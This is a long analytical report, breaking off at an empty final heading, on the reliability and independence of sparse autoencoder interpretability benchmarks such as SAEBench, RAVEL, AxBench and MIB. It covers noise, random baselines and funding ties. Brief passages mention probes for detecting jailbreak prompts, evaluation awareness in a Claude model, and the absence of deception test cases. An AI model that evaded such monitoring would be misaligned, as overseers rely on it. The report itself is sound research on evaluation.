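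### Telling similar SAEs apart

Developers usually compare small variations on one design. Chanin therefore trained four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many nested subsets each training step used. Each version had three training runs with different seeds, and Chanin scored each run repeatedly as it progressed. The scores then vary for three reasons: the version, the training run, and fluctuation within a run. The useful part is

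share due to version = variance between versions / total of the three variances

In simulations of pure noise, this share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. On the real SAEs, only seven of 34 scores exceeded 20%. Three of them measure reconstruction, and one is the fraction of latents that ever fire. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. For the original sparse probing test with one latent, the version accounted for 5% of the variance, while chance differences between training runs accounted for 71%.

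The count of 34 makes the result look slightly worse than it is, because 14 of the scores are SCR and TPP with different numbers of deletions. The four versions may also be about equally good, in which case a metric should not separate them. Still, a developer who ran one of the noisier tests once would get a winner and have no way of knowing that another training run might have produced a different one.

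The metrics also agreed with one another only when the SAEs were very different. A rank correlation of 1 means two metrics put the SAEs in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. The average correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones.

### Checking the scores against known features

None of this establishes that a high score means a better SAE. Chanin used SynthSAEBench to test whether it does, with 35 trained SAEs (five designs at seven levels of sparsity) and one perfect SAE built directly from the true features. Chanin wrote artificial versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tasks and compared each score with MCC, which measures how closely an SAE's directions match the true ones.

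| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features (1, 4 and 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 and 500 deletions) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 and 500 deletions) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Among the trained SAEs, sparse probing had a reasonably good rank correlation with MCC, but its accuracy can get too close to 100% to distinguish them. With 16 latents, probes on nearly every trained SAE were more than 99% accurate, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

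SCR with ten deletions looks about as good as probing by this measure, but it scored the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, so it cannot guide anyone towards a perfect SAE. With 50 or more deletions, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. TPP scores with ten deletions had no relation to quality. They tracked quality better with more deletions, but the relation was even stronger on tasks about features that the SAEs were too small to include, which suggests that TPP was measuring something other than quality.

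Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC went from 0.90 to −0.10 when the artificial data changed slightly. This evidence is weaker because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and moving one of five from first place to last is enough to reduce a perfect correlation to zero.

### What the best metric leaves out

Sae-probes performed best on repeatability and on telling SAEs apart. The evidence linking it to true quality is less direct, because the artificial tasks imitated ordinary sparse probing. Another of Chanin's experiments shows a more serious limit. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. A second damaged version had random weights, adjusted to keep the same number of latents active.

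| SAE | sae-probes | Sparse probing | Automated interpretation | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.881 | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.881 | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.745 | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling ruined the SAE as a description of the model, yet its scores on the probing tests and automated interpretation did not change, because these depend only on when latents fire and not on the directions. Its scores on RAVEL, SCR and TPP fell sharply. A developer who followed Chanin's advice to drop SCR and TPP would therefore have RAVEL as the only audited concept test that checks the directions.

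The random SAE scores 0.745 on sae-probes, which a reader might mistake for the score of a weak but working SAE if they didn't know that random weights score that well. It scores 0.694 on automated interpretation, close to the 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering that the latent does not fire.

### What is left of the result for Matryoshka SAEs

SAEBench ranked Matryoshka SAEs best or near the best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing. The TPP result is the easiest to discard because the noise at 20 deletions was larger than the typical score.

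The SCR result is harder to dismiss. On the SAE that Chanin tested repeatedly, SCR with 20 deletions averaged 0.263, so Matryoshka's lead of at least 30% would be about 0.08, above the 0.03 that noise could explain. SCR's correlation with true quality was also still positive at 20 deletions. But at that setting SCR fell with training in both BatchTopK SAEs and rose slightly in the sparser Matryoshka one, so the size of the lead depends partly on how long the SAEs were trained. This dependence and the perfect SAE's poor score are reason enough not to rely on the SCR result.

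On sparse probing, the designs scored so closely that Matryoshka's position means little. RAVEL's overall score barely changes when the test is repeated on the same SAE, but it can change much more when a new SAE is trained. Korznikov and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.049 across three seeds for a BatchTopK SAE, about 50 times what Chanin measured by repeating the test alone. SAEBench compared one SAE per setting, so Matryoshka's lead on RAVEL is less secure than the low noise in the table suggests, though it appeared at several levels of sparsity.

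The remaining result is the large lead of Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, which they were designed to reduce. Chanin did not audit this metric, so the audit doesn't show how noisy it is. The evidence supports the narrow claim that Matryoshka SAEs show less absorption, and gives some support to the idea that they separate facts better. It doesn't establish that they are the best design overall.

### SAEs with random parts

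If a metric rewards SAEs for learning a model's concepts, an SAE that was prevented from learning should score much lower. Besides SAEs with directions fixed at or near random values, Korznikov and colleagues tested a third handicapped kind. Its encoder weights stayed random, and training could adjust only each latent's direction and the threshold at which it fired.

The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

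| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretation, the SAE whose directions were kept near random scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues say these baselines match trained SAEs, and they extend their conclusion about RAVEL to the other metrics.

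The claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because the headline figures take the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline was close on everything. The one that tied with trained SAEs on RAVEL was six points behind on probing, and the one that came closest on probing was 17 points behind on RAVEL. The researchers also drew its directions to vary in the same way as the model's activations, so they were not purely random. Across all the researchers' settings, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

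Some of the ties between trained and random SAEs on RAVEL also mean little, because neither had much effect. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and an intervention with no effect would score nearly 0.5.

A latent can learn something about a feature without reaching it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature falling within reach of even one latent is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, and infer that these SAEs succeed without learning meaningful directions. That inference depends on whether directions near a random starting point are still effectively random. Suppose a latent starts at (1, 0) and the feature lies at right angles to it, at (0, 1). The rule lets the latent turn until its overlap with its starting point is 0.8, so it can move to (0.8, 0.6). Its overlap with the feature is then 0.6, while two random directions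 in Gemma-2-2B's activation space typically overlap by about 0.02.

A stricter version of the rule casts more doubt on the metrics. When Korznikov and colleagues required an overlap of 0.95 with the starting point, variance explained fell to 0.691, but RAVEL fell only to 0.681 and probing to 0.637. A latent under that rule is not random, since it can still reach an overlap of about 0.3 with a feature, but ideally the RAVEL and probing scores would have fallen further.

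### Why most designs recovered so few features

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test with known features, separate from SynthSAEBench. They packed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the same number of latents as features. When some features were much rarer than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not reveal the difference in recovery.

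The low percentages need context because the SAEs found almost only the common features, and feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of activations down to three in a million. With that spread, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all the times that any feature is on. The test also packs features very closely together, so a feature would typically overlap its closest neighbour by about 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

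Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the designs also failed when every feature was equally common. In that test, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK brought only three of the 3,200 to an overlap above 0.8. TopK lost this advantage on real activations, where its handicapped versions again scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a judgment of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines and report the gap on each metric.

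### Language models with random weights

Randomising the language model also creates a case where there is nothing to learn. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights were random numbers with the same mean and spread. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that the input differed each time a word appeared.

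They scored 100 latents per SAE with fuzzing, a form of automated interpretation in which the judge reads passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. In the largest model, latents from the random copies scored about as well as latents from the trained model, and the control scored close to chance. This agrees with Karvonen and colleagues' results from automated interpretation on a random Pythia-1B.

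The likely reason is that a random network still passes on which word it has just read. An SAE can find a latent that fires on "the", and "fires on the word 'the'" is an excellent description. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If p is the share that falls on each token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it generally stayed lower and did not rise this way.

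So the SAE may be describing a random network correctly, and the mistake is to treat a high score as evidence of learned concepts. The result is also a weaker objection to the score of, for example, a deception latent than to a score averaged over a whole dictionary, because no single word marks deception.

Heap and colleagues cite two findings that seem to conflict with theirs. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that automated interpretation distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. In the other finding, SAEs trained on random chess models recovered very little of the board. The first is compatible with the new result, since the gap between trained and random Pythia models was also wider in small models. The second may be specific to board games, where useful concepts need not be rare or tied to particular tokens.

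### Averages are steadier than single latents

Chanin found that automated interpretation varied by only 0.5% between runs. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored latents from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a larger open model, with four methods of automated interpretation. They then changed one thing at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description.

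For each change they asked how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents:

reliability = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

A reliability of 1 means that every latent keeps its score, and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. The detection method is the closest to SAEBench's, since its judge predicts which passages make a latent fire. Its reliability was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus when only the wording changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when the examples came from a new random draw. For most methods, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

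The two findings are compatible. Chanin measured the average over 1,000 latents, which has about a thirtieth of the noise of a single latent's score. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that averages were fairly stable, with detection scores on Pythia ranging from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. Automated interpretation can therefore compare whole SAEs if everyone uses the same procedure, but a single score is weak evidence of whether a particular latent's description is right, and labs' announcements usually feature particular latents.

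Their main result is that these procedural choices together produce more variance in scores than the design of the SAE does. On Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in one method's scores, and the design for less than 7%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it sets four sources of variation against one and concerns single latents rather than averages. A change in scores between texts can also reflect a real difference, since a latent for computer code should do badly on Wikipedia. But scores also shifted between two general collections of web text, which specialisation does not explain well.

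Fuzzing, the method that Heap and colleagues mainly used, was the least reliable of the four overall, and even rewording a description changed its scores. This unreliability alone is unlikely to have produced their result, because fuzzing did separate the control from the other models. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that researchers repeat the random draw before interpreting any difference, and report the texts, the number of draws, the model used and at least one measure of stability.

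### Does an interpretable SAE steer better?

Even a reliable interpretability score is of limited use if it is unrelated to what people want from an SAE. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three open models, using six levels of sparsity and five designs, not including Matryoshka. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated test and usefulness with AxBench's steering score.

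They compared the SAEs in pairs and calculated Kendall's coefficient:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The result was about 0.30. If there are no ties, this means the more interpretable SAE of a pair is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was about 77% among the sparsest SAEs, and the link disappeared among the densest. Even this modest link may be partly due to the method, because a wrong description both lowers a latent's interpretability score and gives the steering test the wrong concept to look for.

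Wang and colleagues then looked for latents that steer well by turning up each latent and measuring how much the model's confidence in its top predictions changed. Keeping the latents with suitably large changes raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. Selecting latents by Arad and colleagues' output score gave an average of 0.233. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

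Interpretability had no clear relation to how much an SAE gained from this selection, with a coefficient of −0.07. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the latents that steer best. Their measure doesn't show that, because it is the percentage gain, and an SAE that steers badly at first has more room for a large one. The results for all 90 SAEs support a safer conclusion, that a good interpretability score is a weak reason to expect good steering, so anyone who wants to steer should test steering directly.

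### A framework that begins with the goal

Zhang and Wang object that SAEBench's metrics serve no stated goal, and they proposed their own framework in October 2026. It requires that each latent represent one concept, that the dictionary cover every concept that matters, that there be no duplicate or unused latents, and that few latents be active at once.

They propose a new test, called DAME, for the requirement that each latent stand for one concept. It divides latents into four groups by how much of the total activation they contribute, and samples from each group separately so that the average doesn't hide the results for a few very active latents. The judge reads a latent's description and three passages on which the latent fires weakly, moderately and strongly, then has to rank the passages by how strongly it fires. Random guessing would succeed one time in six.

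DAME is harder to pass with a vague description than a yes-or-no test of whether a feature is on. Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features and wrote two descriptions of each, one correct and one that swapped strong and moderate activation. DAME preferred the correct description for all 80 features. None of the yes-or-no methods did so for more than 22, because the two descriptions are equally right about whether the feature is on.

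Across more than 600 SAEs, judges ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute most, and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small but persisted when the researchers changed the explaining and judging models on six of the SAEs. For Matryoshka SAEs, it was four points. The most active latents were also more likely to duplicate others. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" rarely fired together but had similar directions, and adding either direction changed the model's output in nearly the same way. A count of active latents would miss this duplication, because only one of the two is usually on.

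DAME improves on a plain average, but it doesn't remove the need for an answer key. Zhang and Wang say that researchers must know the concepts in advance to check directly whether a latent stands for one concept. For a language model, the test still depends on the chosen level of detail, the sample of texts, and the models that explain and judge.

### Which faults more data can repair

Noise is the easiest fault in a test to fix. By Chanin's formula, eight runs per SAE would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01 in one-latent sparse probing. SAEBench takes three minutes per run for a small dictionary, so eight runs would take less than half an hour. Using more datasets also helps. sae-probes was much steadier than the original test, probably partly because it uses more datasets and trains its probes more carefully.

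Averaging out luck in training takes more compute, because each SAE must be trained several times. Chanin needed about three hours on a high-end graphics card to train an SAE on 300 million tokens. At that rate, training SAEBench's 126 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B twice more would take roughly 1,250 hours. Many of the volunteers and students who work on SAEs could not afford this, though a well-funded group could.

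Repeating runs cannot fix a metric that measures the wrong thing. With ten runs per SAE, TPP with 50 deletions would be precise enough to detect a difference of 0.02, but its score would still fall as training continued. Researchers can catch some of these faults without an answer key when they know which of two SAEs must be worse, as in the tests with a shuffled decoder and a random language model. Passing these tests is a minimum, because a metric can score a ruined SAE below a decent one and still rank two decent ones in the wrong order.

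The remaining faults come from the lack of ground truth. If one dictionary describes an activation with a single latent and another uses two, testing on more text will measure more precisely how well each reconstructs the activation, but it won't show which description the model uses. Artificial data can settle the question only for artificial features, and only for some metrics. Automated interpretation requires real text to describe, and RAVEL requires a model that can answer questions, so Chanin could not check either against SynthSAEBench.

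## How independent the benchmarks are

The harshest audit of SAEBench came from Chanin, who co-wrote the original paper and now works at Decode Research, a small organisation whose staff helped build SAEBench's software. The audit is good evidence that the team tolerates criticism from its own members. But it also means that outsiders who want a second opinion on a lab's methods rely on a small group of people, some of whom work for the labs.

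A benchmark can depend on a lab in several ways. Its authors may work for the lab or receive funding from it. They may need models, SAEs or concept labels from the lab. The lab may also decide which tests to add or drop after publication. The table is based mainly on statements by Huang et al. about RAVEL, Karvonen et al. about SAEBench and Wu et al. about AxBench, and on the acknowledgements in *MIB*.

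| Benchmark | Where the authors work | Who paid | Materials from others | Who controls changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Stanford, Tel Aviv University, Pr(Ai)²R Group | Open Philanthropy, a Stanford institute | Meta's Llama2-7B; Wikipedia text | nobody in practice; others have made their own versions |
| SAEBench | mostly independent or at small organisations; some at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Open Philanthropy; Lambda (computing) | Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope; Pythia; an OpenAI judge | its maintainers |
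| AxBench | Stanford, Pr(Ai)²R Group | Open Philanthropy | Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope; Neuronpedia's labels; data from an OpenAI model | its authors, but anyone can supply new concepts |
| MIB | mostly universities | nine sources, including Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Google and the EU | models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI; public SAEs | its organisers, who hold a private test set |

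Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, is the only source of money common to all four.

### Lab staff helped to design SAEBench

SAEBench lists one of its 15 authors, Samuel Marks, at Anthropic. It gives no employer for Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy or Callum McDougall, but all three evidently worked at Google DeepMind around 2025, since they co-wrote a progress update from its interpretability team that year, which Chanin cites.

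The labs had a larger role than the author count suggests. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager, Marks and Nanda designed the suite and chose its tests, according to the paper's statement of contributions. Marks and Nanda also supervised the project. SAEBench is therefore a borderline case. It counts as independently built if each lab is considered separately, because only one of the four designers worked for Anthropic and only one for Google DeepMind. But it scores SAE designs from both labs, and only two of the four worked for neither.

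The benchmark also draws on Marks's earlier work. Karvonen and colleagues adapted SCR and TPP, the two metrics they present as new, from a method in a paper Marks led. The team trained its SAEs with code adapted from a library that Marks wrote with Karvonen and Aaron Mueller, who later led MIB.

The ReLU design, trained with Anthropic's recipe, came last on five of the eight metrics, which is some evidence that lab staff didn't favor their employers' methods. Lab staff also know how to train SAEs properly, so it is harder for a lab to blame a bad score on incompetence. Wu and colleagues thank Nanda for suggestions on how to select SAE latents for AxBench, which would, if anything, have helped SAEs score better.

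The more plausible worry is about which questions the benchmark is designed to answer. SAEBench's main results compare SAEs only with one another, and Karvonen and colleagues put the comparison with simpler methods in an appendix. *MIB* calls SAEBench much narrower than itself for this reason. People who build SAEs naturally want to know which SAE is best, but an outsider deciding whether to believe a lab may first want to know whether SAEs are any good.

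Chanin's audit has a similar gap, since it leaves out feature absorption. Chanin had a fair reason for this, but was also the lead author of the paper that introduced the metric and helped implement it in SAEBench. An outside auditor might well have included it, because the best remaining evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is their lead on absorption.

### The winners were often the authors' own methods

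A benchmark can be independent of the labs without being independent of the methods it tests. In each of the four benchmarks, a method that at least one of the authors had helped invent did very well.

- **RAVEL:** MDAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came first. It extends DAS, which three of them had helped to develop.
- **SAEBench:** Matryoshka SAEs did best on most of the metrics that involve concepts, and Karvonen and Nanda had co-written a paper on them.
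- **AxBench:** Wu and colleagues' new method, ReFT-r1, was the best at steering with a single direction.
- **MIB:** DAS came first in the track on variables. In the track on circuits, the best method overall was a refined form of attribution patching from a 2024 paper by Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and a colleague. Hanna and Belinkov are both authors of MIB.

This pattern could have innocent explanations. Researchers often build a benchmark because they have an idea about what a good method should do, and they have probably built a method on the same idea. They also know how to tune their own method. The pattern has exceptions too. Prompting beat every steering method that Wu and colleagues had invented, and P-anneal, a design from Karvonen, Rager, Marks and others, came sixth of seven for reconstruction among the sparser SAEs in SAEBench.

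Still, a benchmark's ranking of a rival method is less trustworthy than its ranking of its authors' own method. The authors have every reason to get the best out of their own method, but a rival may lose because nobody on the team knew how to set it up. MIB's public leaderboards, which let a method's supporters try to improve its score, are probably the best protection against this problem. But they work only if supporters take part, and nobody entered an SAE in the 2025 competition.

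### Three of the critical results share authors

RAVEL, AxBench and MIB all found that SAEs did poorly against other methods, and MIB notes that its result agrees with AxBench's. However, Atticus Geiger and Jing Huang co-wrote all three papers, and Geiger also co-wrote the test of SAEs on GPT-2 small. Zhengxuan Wu and Christopher Potts worked on both RAVEL and AxBench. If these researchers have a blind spot about SAEs, it could affect all of these results, so the three benchmarks should not be counted as separate confirmations.

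Other groups have reached similar conclusions, so a shared blind spot is less likely to be the whole explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues, who have no author in common with RAVEL, AxBench or MIB, found that SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement over ordinary ones. This result deserves extra weight because two of them, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had helped create Gemma Scope, the SAEs that performed poorly, and researchers rarely gain from publishing evidence against their own product. Korznikov and colleagues, who share no author with any of the four benchmarks, found that SAEs with random parts could score surprisingly well.

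The benchmarks still involve a small group of researchers. *MIB* thanks Nanda for early feedback, so a Google DeepMind researcher had some part in three of the four benchmarks. That part was large in SAEBench and limited to advice in the other two.

### Testing what the labs release

Three of the four benchmarks run on Google's Gemma 2 and test SAEs from Gemma Scope. Wu and colleagues say they prefer models that already have SAEs because this reduces the cost of training. The choice is sensible, but it lets the lab that supplies the SAEs decide much of what outsiders can study. For example, AxBench could not test Google's largest model because labels were missing. MIB includes Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 but reports no SAE scores for it.

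None of the four benchmarks tests an SAE that Anthropic trained, only ones that others trained using its published methods. The lab that released the most SAEs has therefore received most of the bad scores, while a lab that released none can say that its own are better, which gives labs a reason to release fewer.

SAEBench is less dependent on Google than AxBench because Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of their own. The RAVEL team also trained the SAE used in its original test, although it was a small one. But an SAE that outsiders can afford to train may be worse than a lab's, so a team that trains its own may get a weaker test of its method.

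OpenAI's models supply some of the benchmarks' less visible materials. GPT-4o mini wrote AxBench's positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a supervised method could do well partly by learning to tell the two models' writing styles apart. An SAE latent chosen by its label does not have this advantage. The trap examples in Wu and colleagues' detection test limit the problem because GPT-4o mini wrote them too, and a method that had learned only its style would wrongly flag them.

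SAEBench relies on the same OpenAI model for automated interpretation. If OpenAI withdraws it, researchers will have to switch to another model, and new scores may not be comparable with old ones. RAVEL and MIB avoid this problem because they compare a model's answers with answers worked out in advance.

### Who can change the tests

RAVEL's data is public, and SAEBench and MIB each made their own version of the benchmark. A benchmark that anyone can copy is hard to rig, but two papers that report a "RAVEL score" may be reporting results from different tests.

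Karvonen, Rager and three people at Decode Research built and maintained SAEBench's software, and they invited others to contribute metrics in a standard format. They have accepted at least one important outside idea, since sae-probes is based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues. Dropping SCR and TPP would require more openness, because they are the team's own metrics.

MIB's organisers have the most control, because only they can see the private test set. Outsiders can check the methods on the public test set, but they cannot reproduce the final scores and have to trust the organisers.

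### What the main funder asked for

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) is a guide for researchers seeking its technical AI safety funding. It covers 21 research areas, and *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* puts the planned spending at roughly $40 million over five months. The guide cannot have prompted RAVEL or the trial version of SAEBench, which already existed, but it shows what the funder thought such benchmarks were for.

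Interpretability benchmarks are one of the 21 areas, but not one marked as a favourite. The guide says researchers don't agree on how to measure progress or on how much evidence a claim about a model's internals needs. It invites applicants to argue for a particular goal and turn it into a benchmark, or to build networks with a known algorithm inside, as Gupta and colleagues did in InterpBench. It asks for more realistic networks than theirs, for example ones that carry out many algorithms at once. InterpBench is not useful for judging SAEs, but a similar test using such networks could be.

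The funder does not seem to have wanted favourable results for SAEs. In its guide, it lists several of their known faults and asks for research that stress-tests the assumptions behind them. For practical uses of interpretability, one of its favourite areas, it requires a comparison with the strongest methods that do not use the model's internals. AxBench's comparison with prompting is a test of this kind.

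The guide could narrow the field by suggesting that anyone who proposes a new way of finding features should test it on the suitable parts of SAEBench. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for SAEBench, so a fault in the benchmark could influence which methods looked promising enough to fund next. An applicant who followed the advice in 2025 might have reported TPP scores, which Chanin now says nobody should use. The guide reduces this risk by warning against small changes that merely raise a score and by stating a preference for methods that differ substantially from existing ones.

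Second, its section on benchmarks describes them as a way to measure and speed up progress, and doesn't mention using them to check what AI companies claim. A benchmark designed to help researchers improve SAEs will tend to use concepts that are easy to label, such as professions and spelling, while one designed to check a lab's announcement would have to include deception or power-seeking, even if those are hard to score.

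### The funder's ties to Anthropic

Open Philanthropy has close personal links to Anthropic, one of the labs whose methods these benchmarks test. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, so its reporting on these links is not entirely independent either.

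Much of the organisation's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that the couple have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who assess grants to list relationships and financial interests that might affect their judgment, and to update the list at least once a year. The list covers family, partners, close friends and former employers. Depending on how serious a conflict is, the legal team may recommend telling the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the staff member off the case. These rules are reasonable for staff, but the public summary does not mention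 Anthropic or discuss the investments of the donors whose money the organisation gives away.

No published evidence suggests that these ties affected any of the four benchmarks. None of the papers describes the funder choosing tasks or approving results. The money also paid for AxBench, which weakened Anthropic's general claim that SAE latents steer better than simpler directions. But a funder can also influence a field by turning down proposals, and readers cannot see which benchmarks were never built as a result. The papers do not state the size of their grants, so readers cannot tell which of the four would have gone ahead without the money.

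The ties may soon become more directly financial. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for charitable money from Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings. Future tests of Anthropic's methods could then depend on money from people who became rich through Anthropic. Those donors might want rigorous tests, and many of them work on AI safety, but readers would still have more reason than they do now to check who paid for a favourable result.

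### Other sources of money

MIB had the widest range of support of the four papers and is the only one to report money from companies that build leading models. An OpenAI grant supported Hanna, and a Google gift supported Belinkov, whom the paper credits with conceiving the benchmark. Google's SAEs still did worse than plain neurons in almost every comparison. Belinkov also had a European Research Council grant, and other authors had academic fellowships, so no single funder could easily have stopped the project.

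Some related work had no direct support from Open Philanthropy. Chanin's audit acknowledges only a British public research grant and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also hosted the work on SAEBench. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered new private funding of $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. Such projects would need test cases of deception with known answers, which none of the four benchmarks contains.

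## How labs have responded to outside tests

Outside tests can change what labs do as well as what readers believe, but their influence on labs is hard to identify because labs run their own tests at the same time and researchers move between labs and outside groups. The best evidence is a lab's statement that outside work was a reason for its decision. Without one, a change of course soon after an outside result may be a coincidence.

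### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had worked extensively on SAEs, including Gemma Scope, and wanted to know whether SAEs helped with a task that matters outside interpretability research. It chose detecting harmful requests, including those that use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

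The researchers expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few SAE latents is less able to do this. If the latents match the model's concepts, the probe should rely on the ones relevant to harmfulness.

The researchers tested this on the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-9B, with 4,046 training prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks. Other prompts wrapped harmful text in a harmless task, such as counting its words, so that a probe could not succeed just by spotting dangerous vocabulary. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new wrappers, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

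The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAE lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained linear probes on its reconstructions of the activations, performance fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

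Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. One of the latents that best separated the two classes did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this clue and others like it, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults in datasets without using an SAE, by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

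### Whose evidence changed DeepMind's mind?

The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as a tool. Smith and colleagues call their probing results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify the change. They also cite negative results on probing (Kantamneni and colleagues), steering (Wu and colleagues) and unlearning (Farrell and colleagues).

Outside tests influenced DeepMind's decision, and the lab said so. But the evidence was not entirely from outside, because two members of the DeepMind team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. AxBench is a clearer case of outside influence because it had no DeepMind authors. The team did not list SAEBench scores among its reasons, although one SAEBench metric was adapted from Farrell and colleagues' experiment.

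In an online exchange, a member of the DeepMind team gave Marks, the Anthropic researcher who helped design SAEBench, several reasons for the decision. Attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had shown faults such as absorption and missing concepts, and the few successes seemed contrived. Team members disagreed about how much weight to give their own probing experiment.

Marks objected that the experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs, because even an SAE that perfectly broke activations down into understandable concepts might not produce better probes. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and a negative answer should lower expectations for interpretability in general. The team member replied that a close second would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that either the SAE had missed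 the concept of harmful intent or the model had no such concept.

Marks seems right that the result is weak evidence of how accurately SAEs describe a model. Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe here. But they were deciding how researchers should spend their time, and for that decision it matters a lot that a method that needs far fewer resources worked almost perfectly.

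By the end of 2025 the team had moved further in this direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for judging research by measurable tasks that connect to specific safety goals. As an example, Nanda used a rival lab's work rather than an outside benchmark. In Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

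### What Google DeepMind reported for Gemma Scope 2

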